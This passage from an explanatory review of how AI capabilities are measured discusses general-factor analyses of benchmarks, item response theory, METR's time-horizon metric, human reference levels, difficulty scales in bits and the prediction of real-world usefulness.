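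The dominant factor broke up because Kearns replaced percentages with adjusted log-odds, not because the analysis included size. Kearns also analyzed the adjusted scores without size, and the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. The scale of the scores can therefore affect how dominant a general factor looks.

Including size improved the AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But the version without size was slightly better on measures of absolute fit.

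Kearns also tested how well the top AI models' scores could be predicted. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the AI models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models to fit the relation between those capabilities and scores on the omitted task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the new model. The new model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task.

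Kearns's results show that the general factor is closely linked to model size, but they don't show that the factor is illusory. Size explains less than half of the factor. And larger models may score higher on every task because they are more capable in general, in which case size is a cause of general capability rather than a rival explanation.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the same leaderboard but analyzed answers to individual items from six benchmarks. It separated a general factor from a factor specific to each benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. After allowing for the general factor, the same increase raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52 units and changed the other five by no more than 0.13.

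### How distinct are the abilities?

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures. They repeatedly sampled items from each benchmark, fitted every structure and checked how well each one predicted held-out answers. In the last column of this table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations between items | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
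| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The chosen structure, a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, did well at both fitting the correlations and predicting new answers. A general factor alone was only a little worse at prediction. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations best but predicted new answers poorly, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

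The benchmark factors don't correspond neatly to distinct capabilities. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, flexible structures still fit the data well. Results on some items were also related in ways that none of the six structures explained, including some items from different benchmarks.

Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average makes the most difference at the top. When Hardy and colleagues did this, about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Part of that change may come from their method, because it also uses a model's size, type of training and contributor to estimate its position.

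#### Science and other subjects in MMLU

A statistical test can separate two abilities that are almost the same in practice. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed 1,000 open models' answers to MMLU's 14,042 items. MMLU's designers classify 19 of its 57 subjects as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), so Paquin and Jain estimated one ability for the STEM items and another for the rest. The correlation between the two was 0.965, but using two abilities predicted held-out answers better than using one. They conclude that MMLU mixes "fundamentally separable constructs".

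The two abilities are barely separable. Their correlation is 0.965, so either one accounts for 93% of the variation in the other. Adding the second ability to the predictions multiplied the probability assigned to the model's actual result by an average of only 1.0003. This improvement is statistically clear because it was measured on about 704,000 held-out answers.

The correlation between ability in STEM and ability in other subjects is so high partly because the models range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. If the models' overall abilities were a third as spread out, but the gaps between their two abilities stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.69. The two abilities were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other for 83.5% of the models, but a few models had unusually large gaps. Qwen2-72B, for example, was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM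 than at the other subjects.

Paquin and Jain also tested how well the total score works for choosing a model for STEM work. Of the 50 models with the highest total scores, 11 (22%) weren't among the 50 best on the STEM items. Much of this difference arises because the STEM score uses fewer items than the total score. With random sets of the same number of items, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out. With random groups of 19 subjects, 22.4% did, so the STEM subjects changed the ranking no more than other groups of subjects would. Paquin and Jain accept that the 22% isn't separate evidence for two abilities.

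Their broader claim, that MMLU's total score mainly measures recall of facts and not reasoning, has weaker support. It relies partly on nine features of the questions' wording, such as how often names appear, which together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the benchmark. Under the strictest test, only the frequency of names was related to difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM subjects. Whether a subject is STEM is also only a rough guide to whether it tests reasoning. As Paquin and Jain point out, college biology is a STEM subject that needs a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM.

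### Abilities that training can change separately

Some abilities differ more from the others because developers work on them separately. Hardy and colleagues found this for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. After allowing for size and other differences, models with a chat template, which usually means they were trained to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval than models without one. They scored 0.22 units lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, the reasoning puzzles told as stories.

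Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may weaken some kinds of reasoning. But the loss on MuSR was much less consistent than the gain on IFEval. A chat template also changes the format of the items, which could explain part of both differences.

Epoch AI found a similar sign of developers' choices in a principal component analysis of benchmarks from 2023 onward. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

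Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, partly because many scores were missing and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If the general factor predicted models' results on it well, that would be evidence of a shared capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

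#### Safety and reasoning

Whether a model refuses harmful requests depends on what its developer wants as well as on what the model can do. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, analyzed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. It used a version of item response theory extended to cover several abilities at once. The method was not given information about which benchmarks tested reasoning and which tested safety, but it found two main dimensions that matched those categories.

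| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Not providing dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

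The benchmarks that best match the safety dimension have correlations with it near −1, which still indicates a close match because a dimension's direction is arbitrary. BBQ is meant to test for bias, but its scores correlate with reasoning ability. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what. On WMDP, models that reason better get lower scores because dangerous knowledge counts as a failure.

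Ai2's method correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers. A baseline that used each model's overall benchmark score to predict its result on every question was right 70% of the time. That baseline ignores the difficulty of the questions, so the 9-point gain doesn't show how much the second dimension adds. The plain average was slightly better than Ai2's method at ranking models on held-out questions.

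The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were about safety, and without them the analysis could not have found a safety dimension. It can also be hard to tell what a dimension represents. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension doesn't adequately describe results on HarmBench alone, but it didn't show what the additional dimensions represent.

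### Do tests made for people find the same abilities?

Freiesleben's proposal to begin with a theory of human abilities would be easier to carry out if models' scores grouped in the same way as people's, but so far they mostly haven't. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into human categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They ended up with the general factor and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with knowledge of particular subjects.

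*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists designed for people. The tasks fall into five groups: working memory, control of attention and responses, memory for events, social reasoning, and awareness of one's own knowledge. The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size reduced its share to 27%.

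If tasks fell into the same groups for models as for humans, a model's scores on two working memory tasks should help predict its score on a third, beyond what the first component already predicts. Adding the scores from the same group reduced the prediction error by 3%, with a 95% interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. About 15% of all possible groupings with the same group sizes predicted at least as well as the human one. Hou and colleagues would probably have detected groups about as strong as those in one set of human data. In 97 of 100 simulations with groups of that strength, no more than 5% of groupings predicted at least as well as the correct one.

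The tasks may not measure the same things in models as they do in people, though. Most of the text stays in the model's input, so the model doesn't have to remember it. On their first attempt at a list of 16 words, models recalled 13.5 on average and people recalled 7.2. The comparison with people is also imprecise. Among 345 people, correlations were on average 0.16 higher between tasks in the same group than between tasks in different groups. Among models, they were 0.02 lower, but the 95% interval for the gap between these two differences included zero.

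Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models' answers didn't group into the five traits that psychologists find in people.

Separate parts inside a model wouldn't contradict a general factor. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models develop a modular organization, as human minds do. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so if larger or better-trained models improve in every module at once, their scores will still have a strong general factor.

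### When is one number enough?

One number is usually enough to compare models that are far apart. Suppose each model's ability in a particular field differs from its overall ability by a typical 0.3 logits, independently of other models. The chance that the weaker model overall is better in that field then depends on the overall gap:

| Overall gap between two models | Chance that the weaker one is better in a given field |
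|---|---|
| 0.2 logits | 32% |
| 0.5 logits | 12% |
| 1 logit | 1% |

An overall index is useful for tracking progress over several years or ruling out a model that is far behind. Someone choosing among the leading models needs results from the relevant field, because the overall gaps between those models are small. Separate scores are also necessary when the field depends on something developers train separately, such as following instructions, operating a computer or refusing harmful requests. If reasoning and refusal scores were averaged, a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

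A profile of a model's abilities may also help predict how it will do on tasks that no benchmark covers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes research in *Nature* that uses such profiles to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

A profile of several abilities takes more testing than a single score, however. Estimating five unrelated abilities as precisely as one requires about five times as many items. If the abilities are closely related, results on one also help estimate the others, but then the profile adds less information to the single score. For most models in the MMLU study, separate scores for STEM and other subjects would have been nearly the same.

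## Can scores be tied to something outside the tests?

A scale built only from test results shows which of two models is more capable and by how many units, but not what either model can do. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 has 1.60. These numbers predict scores on the benchmarks that went into the scale, but they don't show whether GPT-5 could do a programmer's work for a day.

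Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting scores by comparing them with the gaps between familiar models. GPT-5 scores about one unit higher than GPT-4, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a unit above GPT-4. This helps people who have used those models, but their impressions are vague, and nobody can picture a model two units above the best one available.

Scores' lack of meaning outside the tests also affects claims about how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis thinks no existing measure has one. The best-known attempt to supply one uses the time people need to do the same tasks.

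### Human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

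METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain how METR times the tasks. Typically about four professionals attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task is timed at two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

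METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits this curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants for the model. This is a response curve in which the logarithm of human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β, and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2, β = 0.6 and time in minutes, the curve gives:

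| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

The same model has an 80% horizon of only 26 minutes. Someone who needs reliable results should therefore look at the shorter figure.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

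#### Recent horizons

METR's estimates of AI time horizons have risen from seconds to hours. The figures below also draw on Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
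| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few long tasks and the model solves most of the shorter ones. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

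METR updated its evaluations in November. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that a person has to judge.

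#### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. Counting the human attempts that failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

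The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the error cancels when the models are compared. But if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, their times would make long tasks look too short, and the error wouldn't cancel. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

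#### What a longer horizon means

Nguyen and Fithian also question whether doubling the horizon always represents the same progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The two replaced this linear relationship with a flexible curve and fitted it to results from 26 models. Difficulty rose with human time overall but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

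The flexible curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But when Nguyen and Fithian left out the conversion to minutes and just rescaled the models' estimated abilities, the result explained 99.6% of the variation in METR's published horizons (an R² of 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of relative ability on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

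Nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond the longest current tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Human time also doesn't predict success equally well in every field. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it is a poor predictor of success at understanding videos, and another group's similar result for a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an employee's job for a day. METR timed people who were new to each task, as a freelancer or new hire would be, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite measure of success, and involve no colleagues or clients.

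### Converting a capability score into hours

Ho and colleagues linked their scale to METR's with this formula, where C is a model's capability:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula has no stated unit for the horizon, but minutes fit the published figures. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.8 minutes, close to METR's 4, and GPT-5 about 3 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. A capability of 2.6 corresponds to a horizon of 2.5 hours, and each 0.19 increase in capability doubles the horizon.

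When fitted to about 60% of the models that had both measures, the conversion predicted the horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough models in common with METR for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62.

| Used to predict the time horizon | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined capability scale | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 benchmarks | 0.62 |
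| SWE-bench Verified | Below 0 |

FrontierMath's result comes from only about ten models, so it is less impressive than it looks. A value below zero means predicting the average horizon for every model would have worked better. A negative value is odd for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software work as METR's suite does, but small samples and varied scaffolds may explain it.

Combining benchmarks gives the prediction a broader basis. But capability and time horizons have both risen from year to year, which alone would produce a correlation between them. A high R² among models released within a few months of each other would be stronger evidence that the conversion works.

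The conversion gives predicted time horizons for models that METR never tested, assuming that the benchmarks' mix of skills carries over to software work. A model that scores high because of its mathematics may get a longer predicted horizon than it can manage as a programmer. The formula also magnifies errors, since overestimating capability by 0.2 units doubles the predicted horizon. Ho and colleagues project a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even the low end is far longer than any task in METR's suite.

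### Human performance levels

Human benchmark scores offer another reference point. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on Ho and colleagues' scale by treating each group as a model. It took the groups' scores from published studies and used 30 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly technical and scientific ones.

| Group | Capability | Scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 35%, TriviaQA 80%, ScienceQA 88% |
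| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA-Diamond 22%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72%, GSM8K 97% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA-Diamond 70% and 81%, MMLU 90% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 80% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

GPT-5 is at 2.81 on the lab's version of the scale, between the levels of a domain expert and a committee of experts. The lab estimates that the leading models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. It projects that they will reach the top performer's level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

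That interval looks too narrow for a target that depends on two scores. One is from a top player of GeoBench, which uses images, and the other is from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other entries have equally weak support. The generalists' 40% on MATH is one computer science student's score, the experts' 90% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators, and the 80% on PRBench is how often experts agreed with one another.

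The choice of questions can distort the human scores too. GPQA-Diamond includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. This selection helps explain why the non-experts scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It also favors the original experts, who scored 81%, while experts OpenAI recruited separately scored 70%.

"Expert level" on this scale means a model is about as accurate as the tested experts on closed questions, often under a time limit, not that it can replace them. Ho and colleagues' formula would give a model at 2.54 a time horizon of about two hours, but human experts finish projects that take months. When a reader objected that experts still have jobs, the lab replied that its levels apply only to these benchmark tasks, and it wrote in its report that real work also involves ambiguity, social context and long effort.

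The method assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and models. This assumption failed in the lab's own results, where the average human ranked above domain experts when all 38 benchmarks were included. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, while experts had taken difficult science tests. Ordinary people therefore got credit on the fitted scale for solving "hard" items. Leaving out eight benchmarks restored the expected order but also removed some of the clearest evidence that human and machine abilities differ.

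### Difficulty without test takers

Calibration can't rate the difficulty of an item that no person or model has attempted, and it can't rate it precisely if every attempt has failed. Researchers have tried to estimate difficulty from the task itself instead.

#### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out 18 scales for the demands a task can make, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above for very high demand. A language model uses these descriptions to rate every test item. Researchers then measure a tested model's success rate at each level and define its ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

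A model with an ability of 4 in scientific knowledge and 2 in logical reasoning will probably solve an item rated 3 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, but fail one rated 1 for knowledge and 3 for reasoning. A single difficulty value could be the same for both items, so it would not reflect this difference. The separate ratings may also explain why the model failed, and they are available before any model has attempted the item.

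This approach assumes that the scales include whatever makes a task hard for a model, and that the rater applies them correctly. People wrote the descriptions, so the levels partly reflect what people find demanding. Counting the letters in a word would be rated low on most demands, but language models long got it wrong because they process text in multi-letter fragments. An evaluator can check for such gaps by testing whether a model's success rate falls as the rated demands rise.

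#### Measuring difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a mathematical definition instead. The test gives a model the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. For example, "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" follows the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item is easy if a short, predictable hint is enough for a reference model to continue the sequence quickly:

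difficulty = the smallest value, over all hints that work, of [cost of the hint + log₂(tokens used)]

The number of bits in a hint depends on the probability the reference model assigns to its words. A word fragment with a probability of 1/8 adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the best hint has 20 bits and the reference model then uses 1,024 tokens to find the answer, the tokens add log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, and the difficulty is 30 bits. Someone who tried hints in order, from fewest bits to most, might need about 2³⁰ steps, and each additional bit of difficulty would double that number. If the reference model can continue the sequence without a hint, the difficulty depends only on the number of tokens it uses.

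The sequence must also have one clearly best continuation. The test excludes "a, b, b, c, c", for example, because two about equally simple rules continue it differently. If the nth letter appears n times, the next term is c, but if every letter after a appears twice, it is d.

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences automatically, and 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as the reference. Twelve models then attempted those 51. Across all the models, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, so models generally did worse on harder items. Much simpler measures also worked fairly well. One that used only the visible part of each sequence had a correlation of −0.68.

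A model's ability is the number of bits at which its success rate falls to one half. For ten of the models, this ability correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.25 to 0.94.

This method lets a weak model write and check questions that a much stronger one can't answer, because the model writing a sequence starts from its rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted success rate fell below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits. This leaves room to measure better models, although few items lie in that range.

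A scale in bits also has a unit with a definite meaning and a true zero, unlike a logit scale. But the number of bits depends on the reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability was about 160 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference, 152 with a model from another family, and 239 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose items weren't hard enough to measure Sol well. A difficulty rating can also be too high, because the search may have missed a hint that needs fewer bits.

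Even a perfect rating in bits would measure only how hard it is to find the rule behind a sequence. To judge programming ability by it, an evaluator would still have to show that models that solve sequences with higher ratings also write better programs.

### Predicting results on other tasks

An ability estimate is useful in practice if it predicts what a model will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this with 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They gave each model a general ability and three more specific ones:

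ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(G + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + k₃θ₃ − b)

G is the general ability, the three θ values are the specific abilities, and each k shows how much the item depends on one of them. As before, a is the item's discrimination and b its difficulty.

The researchers calibrated the items on 55 models and tested the method on the other 10. They repeated this with 20 random splits. For each test model, the method chose the items that would most improve its predictions for the remaining tasks. After 16 answers, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and after 128 answers, the error was below 6 points.

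Some of that error is unavoidable because each task score comes from 128 items. At a true score of 70%, chance alone would produce an average error of about 3 points. Choosing items that were informative for their length reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to about 22,000.

These predictions give an ability estimate a concrete meaning by translating it into expected scores on more than a hundred tasks. But the tasks were new only to the model being tested. The method had already estimated each item's difficulty and the abilities it required from the answers of the 55 calibration models. The 163 tasks also came from only 27 benchmarks, so many shared a benchmark. Predicting scores on a task that no model has tried is much harder, and would require another way to estimate difficulty, such as rated demands.

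The main analysis also left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them. With an average error of 6 or 7 points, the method can rule out a model that is clearly too weak for a task, but it can't tell the leading models apart.

### From scores to real work

Predicting one benchmark from others doesn't show whether the results are useful to anyone. Software offers some direct evidence because the people who maintain a project can review a model's changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and the project's conventions. If that proportion held for a model that scored 80%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its solutions. They reject some human programmers' work too, so the gap between models and people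 is probably smaller than this suggests.

METR found a similar drop in its follow-up work when it judged models' solutions as a whole, not just by automatic tests. A benchmark score can therefore correctly show whether a program works and still overstate how much labor the model saves, because somebody has to clean up the code.

Hong (2026) describes in the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on an index evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work. But because every model fell short, the result doesn't show whether models with higher scores came closer to the standard.

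METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured a difference between two models in hours of human work. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

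Random assignment makes this better evidence of a model's practical value than a correlation between scores, since stronger researchers couldn't choose the better model. But the study was a pilot with one task, and two models aren't enough to show how usefulness rises with a score. Repeating it with ten models spread across the index would give a rough estimate of how many hours an index point saves on that kind of work.
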